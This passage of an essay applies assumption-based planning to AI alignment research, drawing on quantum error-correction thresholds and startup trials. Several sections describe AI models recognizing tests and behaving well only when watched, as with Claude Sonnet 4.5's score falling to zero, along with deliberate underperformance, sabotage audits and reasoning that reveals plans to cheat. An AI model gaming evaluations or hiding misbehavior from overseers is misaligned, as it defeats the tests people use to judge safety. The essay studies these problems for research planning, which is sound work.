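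Commitments also affect how far ahead a group needs to look. Dewar and colleagues set the planning horizon by the longest response that planners would have to begin today. If one assumption could fail in 25 years and the response takes eight, the planners can wait 17 years before they start. If another could fail in 20 years and the response takes 20, they have to start now, and the horizon is 20 years. The alignment group's slowest response might be to hire someone with different skills, which could take nine months. If its central belief might fail in nine months, it should start looking for that person now, but it doesn't have to know what it will be trying to achieve in ten years. The group can only guess when the belief might fail, which is the weak point of this calculation.

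A new group may have no staff, equipment or rejected projects to look at. It could adapt the Army's costing exercise by asking which ideas it would keep if it could afford only half of them. If the members can't agree, a method that starts from gaps in their knowledge will probably help them more than ABP.

### An invented change of goal

This example is invented, though an interpretability team at Google DeepMind did change its goal. A research program wants to verify that an AI system is honest by examining its internals, the calculations that turn a question into an answer. The researchers hope to learn what the system takes to be true and compare this with what it tells users. After two years, they can do this for small systems but not for large ones. They decide instead to catch dishonest answers in tests, by asking the same questions under conditions that make lying more or less rewarding.

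The program had listed five assumptions. The researchers now apply the negation test to each one again.

| Assumption | If it is false, what happens to the original plan? | If it is false, what happens to the new plan? |
|---|---|---|
| The system has internal states that represent what it takes to be true | It fails, because there is nothing to compare the answers with | It can continue, if "dishonest" just means changing an answer when lying pays |
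| Researchers can learn to read those states in large systems | It fails | It can continue |
| Developers will let the program examine their systems' internals | It fails | It can continue, because the researchers only need to ask questions |
| Researchers can tell a lie from an honest mistake | It fails, because they can't check their readings against known lies | It fails, because a wrong answer may be a mistake |
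| Developers will hold back a system that the program finds to be dishonest | It has to change, because the findings would have no effect | It has to change for the same reason |

The three assumptions about internals no longer apply, but the other two still do. This step can only shorten the list, though. To find out what the new plan assumes, the researchers have to work backward from its choices, as they presumably did for the old one. When they do, they find two more assumptions.

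One assumption of the new plan is that the system answers in tests as it would in real use. The original plan did not need this assumption, because the researchers meant to watch the system's internals during real use. The new plan would be close to worthless if systems behaved well only when they recognized a test. Developers already face this problem. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an update to Petri, an automated tool for auditing models, that makes its scenarios more realistic because models can notice when they are being tested.

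The other new assumption is that the tests keep working after developers have used them many times. If a developer retrains a system whenever it fails and stops when it passes, the system may become good at passing the tests. *Putting up Bumpers*, an April 2025 essay from the AI company Anthropic, suggests that a developer with many different, excellent tests might repeat this cycle of retraining and testing thousands of times without much harm, but that a handful of repetitions could be too many with only two or three tests and some bad luck.

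The essay applies the same warning to methods that examine internals. If a developer retrained a system until its internals looked honest, those internals might become misleading. So the program's original list should have included a similar assumption, and the researchers noticed the gap only when they changed the program's goal.

The test also shows that the new goal is ambiguous. If a dishonest answer is one the system takes to be false, the researchers need to know whether the system takes anything to be true, and the assumption at the top of the table still applies. They don't need to know this if a dishonest answer is one that changes when lying is rewarded. They could have worked on "catching dishonest answers" for months before finding out that they disagreed about what it meant.

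Even an assumption that survives may need another look. The researchers still have to tell lies from mistakes, but they had hoped that reading the internals would eventually help. Now they have to infer the difference from patterns in the answers, which may be harder, so they should recheck their old estimate of how likely they are to succeed.

The program can stop negotiating for access to internals, since those negotiations supported an assumption it no longer needs. But it still employs specialists in reading internals. If it keeps them on that work, it is still assuming that internals will be useful for something, and it should write down what. A list of assumptions drawn only from the new goal would omit this one.

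### Aims that change with methods and beliefs

The invented program changed its goal because its method didn't work on large systems. The philosopher Larry Laudan (1986) gave a general account of such changes in *Science and Values*. He argued that the values, methods and factual beliefs of science depend on one another.

*Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism* (Freedman, 2006) describes the hierarchical view that Laudan opposed. In this view, scientists settle disagreements about facts by appealing to their methods, and disagreements about methods by appealing to their shared aims. If they disagree about aims, they have nothing further to appeal to, and the choice is a matter of taste. Laudan replaced the hierarchy with a "reticulated", or netlike, model, in which what scientists learn about the world can give them a reason to change their methods or aims, and a new method can make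 a new aim reasonable. They temporarily hold one or two of the three (factual beliefs, methods and aims) fixed while they revise another.

Laudan thought that a science's aims, methods and beliefs rarely or never all change together, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*. If the same is true of smaller projects, a group that changes its goal will usually keep many of its beliefs and methods, and some of its list of assumptions will still apply. That is an extrapolation, since Laudan was writing about the aims of whole sciences over long periods, and a small team can change direction after one bad quarter. A team that replaces all three at once has effectively started a new program and should start a new list.

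Laudan also read scientific rules as conditional on a goal. The philosopher Karl Popper told scientists to avoid ad hoc hypotheses, meaning ones they invent just to save a theory from a failed prediction. Freedman reports that Laudan would restate this as advice to people who want to develop very risky theories. Scientists who want something else may not need the rule. Load-bearing assumptions also depend on a goal. The invented program needed access to internals if it wanted to verify honesty by reading them. When it dropped that aim, it no longer needed access, but developers' willingness to grant it had not changed. Writing the goal next to each assumption could help a research group distinguish assumptions it no longer needs from those that turned out to be false.

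It is less clear when a group should give up an aim. Laudan argued that it is irrational to keep pursuing an aim if there are no grounds for thinking anyone could achieve it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this includes aims toward which nobody could measure progress. By that standard, the invented program should have dropped verification once it had no prospect of reading large systems.

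Freedman objects that people can rationally work for world peace or an end to poverty even if they will never fully achieve either. The objection is strong where partial success is valuable, as with poverty. Whether it applies to verifying honesty depends on what the verification is for. A method that reads half of a system's beliefs correctly might catch some lies, so it could be useful as one check among several, but it would be a poor basis for a guarantee. Researchers should therefore consider how valuable partial success would be before they abandon a goal they can't fully reach.

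The philosopher John Worrall raised a different problem for Laudan. If theories, methods and aims can all change, people seem to need something fixed to judge whether a change was an improvement. Worrall wanted to keep Lakatos's account of method fixed, while accepting that nobody could establish it without evidence. Freedman doubts that anything permanent is available, and concludes that scientists can call a change of aims rational only by the standards of a particular research tradition. Those standards are often enough within the tradition.

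A small practical counterpart to Worrall's problem is that a team can make almost any result look like success if it keeps revising its goal. To guard against this, the team can judge its old plan by the old goal before adopting a new one. The team in the invented program should record that it failed to verify honesty in large systems, even if its tests turn out to be useful.

### When the methods are unclear too

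Dewar and colleagues place planning with uncertain means and planning with uncertain goals at opposite ends of a line, but a research group can be unsure of both. In the same year, Turner and Cochrane (1993), in *Goals-and-methods matrix*, sorted projects into four types by asking separately whether the goals and the methods are well defined. Parallel Project Training, a firm that teaches project management, lists construction and engineering projects as typical of the type in which both are clear. The other examples in this table are invented.

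| | The methods are clear | The methods are unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is clear | Building a bridge | Reading what a large AI system takes to be true |
| The goal is unclear | Running thousands of honesty tests before agreeing on what counts as dishonest | Setting out to study AI honesty without a particular question |

The matrix helps show where a group can look for assumptions. A group with a clear goal can ask what would have to be true for anyone to reach it. A group with clear methods can ask why it chose them over others. If neither is clear, the group can look only at its people, its equipment and the projects it turned down. ABP helps least in this last case, which describes a lot of early research.

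The invented program moved from the top right of the table to the bottom left. Its researchers gained a method they knew how to use but became less clear about what would count as success. They should therefore worry less about whether they can do the work and more about what the results will mean. A group could miss this if it assumes that changing its goal has only made its work easier.

The matrix depends on the group's own judgment of what is clear. The researchers might have called "catching dishonest answers" a clear goal until the negation test showed it had two meanings. So a group may have to list some assumptions before it can tell which kind of project it has.

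### A list for a direction

A group can also write assumptions for a research direction, a broad choice about where to look that leaves the particular goal open. The essay on bumpers, named after the rails that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter, does this fairly well. Anthropic proposes to build many largely independent ways of detecting misalignment in early AGI systems, those about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. A developer would train a system and examine it with several methods. If there were a warning sign, the developer would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once the system appeared to be well aligned, the developer would deploy and keep monitoring it.

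The proposal depends on one key premise, that detection is feasible, and three further claims explain why the work should be a top priority. The negation test gives a different result for each:

1. Some known technique could probably reveal dangerous misalignment in an early system before it did irreversible harm. If this is false, the whole direction fails.
2. Ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned system. If this is false, developers have little to detect and should spend most of the effort elsewhere.
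3. Existing training techniques can probably align early systems well enough, at least under ideal conditions. If this is false, a developer might retrain forever without success. The work could still provide evidence of danger, and Anthropic expects it to have some value in harder cases like this.
4. Researchers are unlikely to understand misalignment well enough in the short term to predict reliably whether a particular attempt at alignment will succeed. If this is false, theory could replace some of the trial and error, and detection would be less urgent.

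None of the four premises is about a particular technique, so all four would matter just as much if a team switched from reading internals to testing answers, as the invented program did. Both of that program's goals were ways of detecting misalignment, so three of its five assumptions could lapse without affecting the reasons for the wider direction. This suggests keeping two lists of assumptions, one for the current goal and one for the wider direction. A group would rewrite the first whenever its goal changed and keep the second until it had a reason to doubt the direction.

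A direction still has to exclude something. "Make AI safe" would have the same problem as the Army's wish list, because every project fits it. By contrast, Anthropic accepts that the essay's approach largely rules out confident, principled arguments that a system is safe, and puts trial and error ahead of the deeper science that might supply them. Other researchers would make the opposite choice, so they have definite premises to dispute.

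They could start with the evidence that testing can detect misalignment. Anthropic writes that it has seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is some reassurance, but Anthropic would not have seen a system that evaded every test. In January 2026 it published an experiment on whether its audits could catch models it had trained to sabotage the company overtly, and according to the title, they can. A model that tries to hide its sabotage would be a harder test of the premise.

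Anthropic also sets a limit on the premises, because it expects both the retraining process and the reliability of its tests to become doubtful once systems are substantially better than people at reasoning. ABP normally measures its horizon in years, but capability matters more for this direction. Two generations of models might arrive within one annual planning cycle, so a group relying on these premises should review them whenever a much more capable system appears, even if its goal has not changed.

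## Whether warning signs can be observed for systems not yet built

A group that reviews its premises whenever a much more capable system appears still has to know what to look for. ABP requires a signpost to be both unambiguous and genuine. Dewar and colleagues give two examples of false signals, an opponent who sends misleading messages and a bank robber who waves an unloaded gun. They expected ambiguity to be the harder problem, but in AI alignment, false signals may be at least as hard to rule out as ambiguous ones.

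### Signposts for weapons and for politics

The Army 21 workshop built two of its fictional worlds around technology and two around politics. In one of the technological worlds, countermeasures had spread so widely that American long-range weapons no longer worked well. Participants could watch for demonstrations of technology that defeats precision guidance or stealth. They also knew roughly how long it takes to field a weapon after it is demonstrated. If they saw a demonstration, they could therefore conclude that the assumption that long-range weapons would work well was weakening, and estimate how much time they had left.

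A war in which the weapons plainly failed would be an even clearer sign, but it would come too late to be much use. Dewar and colleagues mention the anti-tank weapons that came as a surprise in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. Because such a surprise is possible, they advise the Army to start some hedging without waiting for a sign.

Warning signs were harder to find for the political worlds. In one, the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would prove little, and Dewar and colleagues thought that even seven in a row would not settle the matter. The participants looked hard for one incident that would clearly show this world had arrived, but found none. Dewar and colleagues suggest collecting events for and against the assumption, then judging when one side clearly outweighs the other. A research group can do the same, but it should decide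 beforehand which events belong on which side. Otherwise its members will tend to count whatever favors the view they already hold.

The weapons signposts worked because armies had fielded new weapons many times before. A program to build the first machine of its kind has no such record. But quantum computing researchers found a good signpost by stating their assumptions unusually precisely.

### Noise assumptions for an unbuilt machine

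A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. Qubits can also become entangled, meaning that nobody can fully describe one without the others. Noise easily disturbs qubits, and some early critics concluded it would always ruin long calculations. Error correction spreads one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly checks them for errors without reading the stored information. But the checks introduce errors too, so it wasn't obvious that error correction would help.

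In the late 1990s, several groups proved that it can. Their result is known as the threshold theorem, and *Critique of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Information Processing* (2013) lists its main conditions:

1. Engineers can build machines with any number of qubits.
2. They can prepare qubits in a standard starting state and measure them at the end, with only a small chance of error.
3. They can perform a complete set of basic operations on one or two qubits at a time.
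4. The chance of an error in each operation is below a certain threshold, and errors are sufficiently local and independent of one another.

If all four conditions hold, a quantum computer can calculate as accurately as its users like, with modest overhead. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate* proves a version in which this overhead grows only as a power of the logarithm of the ratio of the calculation's size to the permitted error.

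The *Critique* calls the condition about noise the most important and the most questionable. The condition is certainly load-bearing, because error correction relies on most of the physical qubits being free of errors at any moment. Noise that corrupted a large share of them at once could defeat error correction no matter how many qubits engineers added.

In *Resilient Quantum Computation*, one of the original proofs, Knill, Laflamme and Zurek defined errors as nearly independent if, for any *k* places in the calculation where an error could occur, the chance of errors at all of them is at most *p*^*k*. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of errors at three particular places is at most one in a billion.

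Knill and colleagues thought errors would be roughly independent because physical interactions are mostly local. But they called it potentially "quite unrealistic" to assume that a qubit never leaks out of its two working states, and proposed extra operations to deal with leakage. They also pointed out that one proposed design, the ion trap, seemed to violate independence because every two-qubit operation went through a shared component. Engineers would have to clear that component reliably between operations. Knill and colleagues had in effect carried out the first two steps of ABP for a machine that had not yet been built.

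For years, quantum hardware did not meet all the usual assumptions of fault tolerance. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*, a 2007 review, lists these assumptions and says its author knows of no implementation that satisfies them all.

### Errors that fall as the code grows

The theorem also implies a signpost that people can look for in a small machine. In the surface code, which arranges qubits in a grid, the code distance *d* measures how many physical errors must combine to corrupt the stored information undetected. A code of distance *d* needs 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits. If *p* is the physical error rate and *p*_thr is the threshold, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

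(*p* / *p*_thr)^((*d* + 1)/2).

Raising *d* by two adds one to the exponent, so it divides the logical error rate by *p*_thr / *p*, a ratio called the suppression factor, Λ. If the physical error rate is half the threshold, Λ is 2 and each such increase in *d* halves the logical error rate; if it is twice the threshold, Λ is 0.5 and each increase doubles the logical error rate. The question for a small machine is therefore whether Λ is above or below one.

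In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google Quantum AI and its collaborators reported a Λ of 2.14 ± 0.02. They compared codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 on the same processor, averaging over nine positions for the distance-3 code and four for the distance-5 code so that the result would not depend on one good patch of the chip. The distance-7 code used 101 qubits, including four that removed leakage. Its logical error rate was 0.143 percent per cycle of error correction, and it preserved information 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit.

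Many applications need error rates below one in ten billion. If Λ stayed at 2.14, engineers would have to increase the code distance from 7 to 51 in 22 steps, using 5,201 physical qubits for each logical one. Nobody has tested whether Λ stays the same at these larger sizes.

To anticipate problems in larger systems, Google's researchers ran a repetition code, a simpler code that corrects only one type of error but can reach much larger distances with the same number of qubits. At first, each increase of two in distance cut errors by a factor of 8.4. Beyond distance 15 the improvement slowed, and the error rate leveled off at about one in ten billion per cycle. The researchers traced the worst failures to six bursts in 5.5 hours of running time, each hitting about 30 neighboring qubits at once. A straight-line extrapolation from the small codes would not have predicted these bursts.

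The experiment also shows how a convenient measurement can mislead. How often the researchers' checks detected an error was usually a good guide to how well the code was working. But when they turned on leakage removal in a distance-5 code, detections fell by only 12 percent while Λ rose by 35 percent, because leakage causes correlated errors, which do disproportionate damage. *Bounding quantum gate error rate based on reported average fidelity* (2015) had given a similar warning, that an error rate below the threshold does not show that a machine is fault-tolerant if the noise breaks the theorem's assumptions.

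### The objection about correlated noise

The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued since 2005 that the noise condition may fail for a reason engineers can't remove. In *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, Kalai (2026) explains that he worked backward by asking what kind of noise would make error correction fail. ABP planners ask much the same question when they look for events that could break an assumption.

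Kalai conjectures that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, there is some chance that noise scrambles both of them completely and at the same time. Engineers already expect this when they entangle two qubits directly. But they can entangle two qubits through a third, using two separate operations. If each operation has a 0.5 percent chance of scrambling its pair, then under standard models, the chance of jointly scrambling the two end qubits is 0.5 percent squared, or 0.0025 percent. Kalai expects it to be close to 0.5 percent, about 200 times as high.

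A difference that large could have serious consequences. In a simplified model, Kalai assumes that each pair of qubits has a small chance *t* of an error, and that a third of those errors affect both qubits. He proves that in a large machine, the chance that at least a quarter of all the qubits have errors at once is at least about 0.22*t*. With *t* at 0.5 percent, this would happen at least about once every 900 rounds, whereas it would be extremely rare if errors were independent.

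Kalai also describes a test of the conjecture that needs only three qubits. Experimenters could feed 16 known combinations of inputs into the indirect operation, measure the outputs, and work out how much of the noise affects both qubits. Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher at Google, helped Kalai find a four-qubit example in which the conjecture and the standard models give different predictions. So the two sides agree on an observation that would distinguish their views.

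The agreement has not led to an experiment. Kalai lists the objection that few researchers would spend time on such an unlikely idea, and calls it a fair assessment. An experiment's results might also be hard to interpret, because he thinks the conjectured noise may come largely from familiar problems that engineers expect to fix. If an engineer found correlated errors and removed their cause, Kalai could still predict that more would appear.

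The engineers' record is good so far. On Google's earlier processors, bursts from high-energy impacts came about every ten seconds and limited repetition codes to roughly one error per million cycles. Redesigned junctions in the qubits lowered that minimum error rate by a factor of about 10,000. *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array* (Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the remaining bursts, radiation still shifts the frequencies of many qubits for about a millisecond, or roughly a thousand cycles of error correction, and recommends further protection.

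Google's result does not settle the matter, because a distance-7 code may be too small. Kalai believes, for example, that nobody can prepare a distance-15 surface code with the noise properties that fault tolerance requires. Such a code needs 449 physical qubits. If somebody builds one and its errors keep falling as expected, the conjecture will be much harder to defend.

### What researchers have learned since

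Other machines have passed the same signpost, with qualifications. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that logical errors fell with distance on selected patches of an IBM processor. Theory predicted that the average component of another IBM processor, ibm_phoenix, was good enough. But *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports that a few poor qubits significantly limited the improvement, and the researchers had to work around up to three of them. A machine can therefore perform badly even when the average quality of its components is reassuring.

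A quantum computer that stores information well may still have trouble computing with it. Simulations in *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) suggest that three basic operations on logical qubits do not yet clearly benefit from larger codes at present physical error rates, but would if those rates were halved. A falling error rate in memory is therefore a signpost only for progress in storage, and logical operations need a separate signpost.

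Progress on those operations has been quick. In October 2026, Rosenfeld and Gidney announced in *Bringing the magic* that Google had demonstrated a better way to make "magic states", which error-corrected machines use for operations their codes can't easily perform. The method cut errors about 40-fold and used 54 of the chip's 105 qubits, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique*. In November, Helios, a processor from the company Quantinuum, reached a record-low failure rate of 0.0005 percent. Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, describes this as a sign that fault-tolerant machines may need far fewer qubits than expected. Even so, *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026) describes today's logical qubits as limited in distance and resources.

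Quantum researchers had several advantages that an alignment group lacks. They knew from theory what to measure and which value would be a warning sign. They could build the same code in several sizes and see the trend. Physical noise also doesn't decrease because someone is measuring it.

### Five assumptions about AI progress

One well-known list of assumptions in alignment comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2025. The paper sets out five assumptions about how AI will develop and uses them to choose its research priorities. Its approach depends on each assumption in a different way, so the consequences would depend on which one failed. The signposts in this table are suggestions and don't come from the paper.

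| Assumption | What might signal its failure | How clear the sign would be |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep using roughly today's methods | The leading systems come from a very different method, and existing safety tools don't work on them | Clear, but late if the developer keeps the method secret |
| AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability | Progress stalls near the level of skilled people for years, despite more computing power | Clear, but slow |
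| Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, and 2030 is plausible | Strong evidence narrows the range of dates, or 2030 approaches after a long standstill | Gradual |
| AI could speed up AI research, and so its own improvement | AI does most of the research, but progress doesn't accelerate | Hard to separate from the effects of extra spending |
| General ability will not jump far ahead of gradual increases in computing power and research effort | A slightly larger or better-funded model suddenly gains what people expected to take years | Clear, if somebody tests the model soon after training |

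Two of the five assumptions are partly claims about what is possible. If DeepMind prepares for powerful AI by 2030 and it arrives in 2045, the company will have wasted some effort, but its approach won't have failed dangerously. DeepMind needs the signpost for sudden jumps in ability much more urgently. If ability rises gradually, developers can try a safety technique on each new model and correct it before the next one, but after a sudden jump, the first serious test of a technique may be on a system that can already do great harm.

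Researchers can watch for such a jump because they measure ability regularly. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tracks how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. In November 2026 it reported that this figure was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and that public models now reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set. At that pace the figure would grow about tenfold in a year, to around 270 hours. If a model reached 270 hours next month, after only a small increase in computing power and research effort, that would be strong evidence against gradual progress.

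These measurements have problems too. METR says in the title of its report that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure", and a model could underperform deliberately. But a model can't easily fake success. If it solves a new problem that takes an expert three days, and nobody leaked the answer, it can solve such problems. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence, because a model might behave well only when it recognizes the test.

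All five of DeepMind's assumptions concern the course of AI progress, and none resembles the alignment group's belief about practicing on weaker systems. The obvious sign that this belief had failed would be a capable system misbehaving without its supervisors noticing, so by definition the supervisors wouldn't see that sign.

### A misleading score of zero

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, the model's rate of misbehavior on existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

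Researchers at Anthropic reduced the problem by changing the model's internal activity. They compared that activity on two contrasting prompts, found a direction associated with recognizing tests, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehavior rose to about 8 percent.

The score of zero was an unambiguous sign but not a genuine one. Dewar and colleagues were thinking of human opponents who stage false signs, but the effect here was similar whether or not the model had anything like an intention to deceive.

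The true rate may not be 8 percent either. The researchers only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and suppressing it completely might have raised the rate. But the direction they subtracted might have been mixed up with concepts related to misbehavior, so subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behavior. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but thinks researchers should check for it. Some other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone more often. The team also considers today's alignment tests contrived. The case is good evidence that the original score was misleading, but weaker evidence of how Sonnet 4.5 would behave in real use.

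Google's quantum researchers also got a suspicious zero when their distance-29 repetition code recorded no logical errors. They attributed this mostly to luck in handling the worst bursts of errors, because slightly smaller codes had already shown the errors leveling off. Anthropic's researchers had no such curve to compare their result with, since no theory predicts how often a model of a given size should misbehave. They could treat the sudden improvement as a reason to investigate. That is a useful habit for an alignment group, but a future model's score might fall slowly enough to look like progress.

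The group could also check whether its signposts are failing. It might regularly measure how often models recognize its tests, and trust good scores less as that rate rises. Dewar and colleagues allow for signposts that planners start to monitor only after another has triggered, so a rise in test recognition could prompt a closer look at the model's internals. They also advise planners to consider who is best placed to monitor signposts. An outside group may have no access to the model's internals and would then need the developer's help.

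Many models write out their reasoning while they work on a problem, which gives researchers another source of evidence. This reasoning can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested or plans to cheat. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what models do. If that continues, researchers may lose a good signpost when they need it more.

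### Using a stand-in

One response is to work on proxy tasks, as the DeepMind team now does. These are measurable tasks on today's systems that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. Sonnet 4.5 was a proxy for much more capable models, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls it one of the best available. The long-term aim is to stop those models from behaving differently when they are being tested.

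The post suggests judging a proxy by whether success on it would convince researchers that they were closer to their goal. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss any strategic deception. The more researchers optimize for such a benchmark, the less informative its score becomes. They therefore need to keep asking how the proxy could improve without progress toward the goal, and replace it when that happens.

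Researchers can also choose a proxy that gives up some realism to reproduce the condition likely to cause trouble. The repetition code was less realistic than the surface code because it ignored one type of error, but it reached the very low error rates at which rare bursts began to matter. In alignment, for example, the DeepMind post suggests imitating work on a superhuman system by forbidding researchers to read the current model's outputs and allowing them only to show those outputs to a weaker model.

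The alignment group worries about systems that know more than their supervisors. It could create that gap now by asking people with no training in chemistry to supervise a model on chemistry problems whose answers the group already knows. It could then repeat the exercise with chemistry students and professional chemists. Suppose the professionals catch 90 percent of the model's mistakes, the students 75 percent and the novices 30 percent. Real results would show whether supervision gets worse steadily or drops sharply as the gap widens. This would be roughly equivalent to comparing codes of distance 3, 5 and 7.

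Such a trend would still be weaker evidence than Λ. The group has no theorem connecting the gap between a novice and today's model to the gap between an expert and a superhuman model. The experiment also wouldn't show whether a future model would hide its mistakes on purpose. The group should doubt its central belief if the novices did badly, but much of the doubt would remain even if they did well.

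### Waiting for the system

The other response is to wait, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends for problems where even the best proxies are very poor. Its example is deception in future models that might reason in strings of numbers instead of words. The team considers this problem extremely important but doesn't know what those models will look like, so work on today's proxies might not apply to them.

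Recent history gives this advice some support. Researchers had speculated for years that models would recognize tests and change their behavior, but according to the post, nobody observed more than minor cases before 2025. Anyone trying to suppress the behavior in 2020 would have had almost no examples to work with. Once Sonnet 4.5 showed it strongly, the researchers found a partial remedy before the model's release.

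But researchers can safely wait for a better example only if it will come from a system that is not yet dangerous. That is likely if ability rises gradually, as DeepMind assumes, and much less likely if it jumps. Under ABP's timing rule, researchers must also have enough time to respond.

Suppose the alignment group would need nine months to develop a different supervision technique. If the task lengths that METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be more than five times as long by the time the technique is ready, and the system it was designed for may already be out of date. But if a fix takes only two weeks, like a small change to a test, the group can safely wait until a model needs it.

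The threshold theorem shows what researchers can achieve without waiting for the hardware, but they could describe a qubit and its likely errors mathematically long before they could build a good one. Nobody can yet describe a superhuman AI system that way. The alignment group therefore has little choice but to begin with imperfect proxies for those of its responses that would take a long time. It can wait on the others, as long as it writes down now which observation would end the wait and who will look for it.

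## Whether written assumptions and milestones hold research back in practice

One member of the alignment group expected the list to become a set of commitments, because a funder could hold the group to what it had written about what would change its mind. The closest evidence on whether this happens comes from startup founders, biomedical scientists, volunteers running an imaginary lemonade stand, and managers at an energy research agency. None of them used a list like RAND's, so the results apply to a research group only by analogy.

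### Founders who had to state a theory

In 2016 a team of management researchers in Milan began teaching startup founders to treat a business idea as a scientist treats a theory. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making*, by Gambardella, Camuffo and Cordova, describes a randomized trial that followed 116 Italian startups for about a year. Members of the team and new colleagues then ran further trials in Milan, Turin and London. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) analyze all four trials together, with 759 firms, in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*.

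In each trial, the researchers randomly assigned firms to one of two courses. The two courses covered the same tools, such as interviews, surveys and a one-page chart of how a business makes money, and each instructor taught both courses. In one course, founders could use the tools however they liked. In the other, instructors pressed founders to explain why their business should work, draw hypotheses from that explanation, and test those hypotheses.

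A London founder who sold consumer electronics believed that customers knew little about technology and only wanted to solve a particular problem. If so, the shop should advertise solutions rather than products. The founder tested this by advertising some memory cards as the right ones for specific devices. Those cards sold much better than the others, and memory cards grew to a third of the business.

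Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. They asked whether the founders had abandoned the project, made a major change to what they offered or to whom, or earned any revenue. The table shows how the founders who had to state and test a theory differed from the others.

| Outcome | First trial (116 firms) | All four trials (759 firms) |
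|---|---|---|
| Chance of abandoning the project | 3.5 percentage points higher, but possibly by chance | 9.8 points higher |
| Average number of major changes | 0.26 more | No clear difference |
| Chance of making exactly one major change | Too few firms for this analysis | 8.3 points higher |
| Chance of making more than two | Too few firms for this analysis | 3.7 points lower |
| Revenue | €10,799 higher, but possibly by chance | €6,999 higher |

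These founders abandoned more projects, and on average about 2.7 weeks sooner. If stating a theory made people cling to it, we would expect the opposite. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the rigidity objection, and better than the survey of Shanghai startups could provide, because the training was randomly assigned.

The results on changing direction are harder to interpret. Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision making*, reported that trained founders in the first trial changed direction more. An early working paper on all 759 firms, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported that trained founders changed direction less. In the published version, they changed direction about as much as other founders overall, but were more likely to change once and less likely to keep changing.

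Camuffo and colleagues explain this with a decision rule. A founder commits to an idea if its chance of success is above some threshold. Otherwise the founder considers the next idea, switches to it if it looks likely to clear the threshold, and quits if it doesn't. Suppose the current idea has a 40 percent chance of success and the next one has 55 percent. A founder with a threshold of 50 percent will switch, while one with a threshold of 60 percent will quit. The researchers think stating a theory raises the threshold because it makes founders notice ways the idea could fail. They also think it helps founders rank their ideas in advance and try the best ones first, so after a change or two the remaining ideas aren't worth trying.

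The researchers developed this explanation after seeing the results. Someone who believes the rigidity charge could instead argue that the theory narrowed the founders' search, and that they gave up once they had tried the few ideas it allowed. Trained founders who changed direction did better if they changed only once, which fits the ranking explanation. It could also mean that founders whose first change worked had no reason to make another, but then untrained founders should show the same pattern, and the researchers found no sign that they did.

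Hirschman would have worried instead that the trained founders saw their difficulties too clearly and abandoned ventures they could have rescued. The revenue figures are evidence against this because they include the firms that quit, but they are weak evidence. Many of the firms earned nothing, one earned about €1.5 million, and a venture that needed five years to pay off would look like a failure after 16 months.

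The training also changed the founders' habits only a little, raising the average score for how scientifically they made decisions by about 0.3 on the assistants' scale from 0 to 5. Founders who fully adopted the approach may have changed their behavior much more than founders did on average. Several of the people who developed the approach also ran the later trials. The FLoRA Replication Atlas' page on *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision‐making* lists no replication of the 2024 study so far.

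The trials differ from open-ended research in two main ways. The London founder could quickly find out whether the memory cards sold, whereas the alignment group may wait years to learn whether its central belief is true. Also, nobody took money away from founders who dropped a hypothesis. The trials therefore show what happened when people stated and tested their assumptions without anyone holding them to those assumptions. They can't separate the effects of stating and testing, because the training combined the two.

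### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grants

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US government's main funder of medical research, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), to support three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on Capecchi's earlier work. The third would work only if DNA introduced into a mammal's cell found its matching sequence there, and the reviewers thought the chance of that was vanishingly small. The NIH awarded the grant but advised Capecchi to drop the third project. Capecchi put almost all the effort into it anyway and had strong evidence within four years. The reviewers of the renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice," and in 2007 Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

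Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story to show what Capecchi risked. The NIH would have stopped his funding if he hadn't produced good data by the deadline. Everyone involved knew the project's load-bearing assumption, and that knowledge didn't hold Capecchi back, though the deadline might have stopped a more cautious scientist. The story may also be unrepresentative, because people seldom tell stories about scientists who ignored their reviewers and turned out to be wrong.

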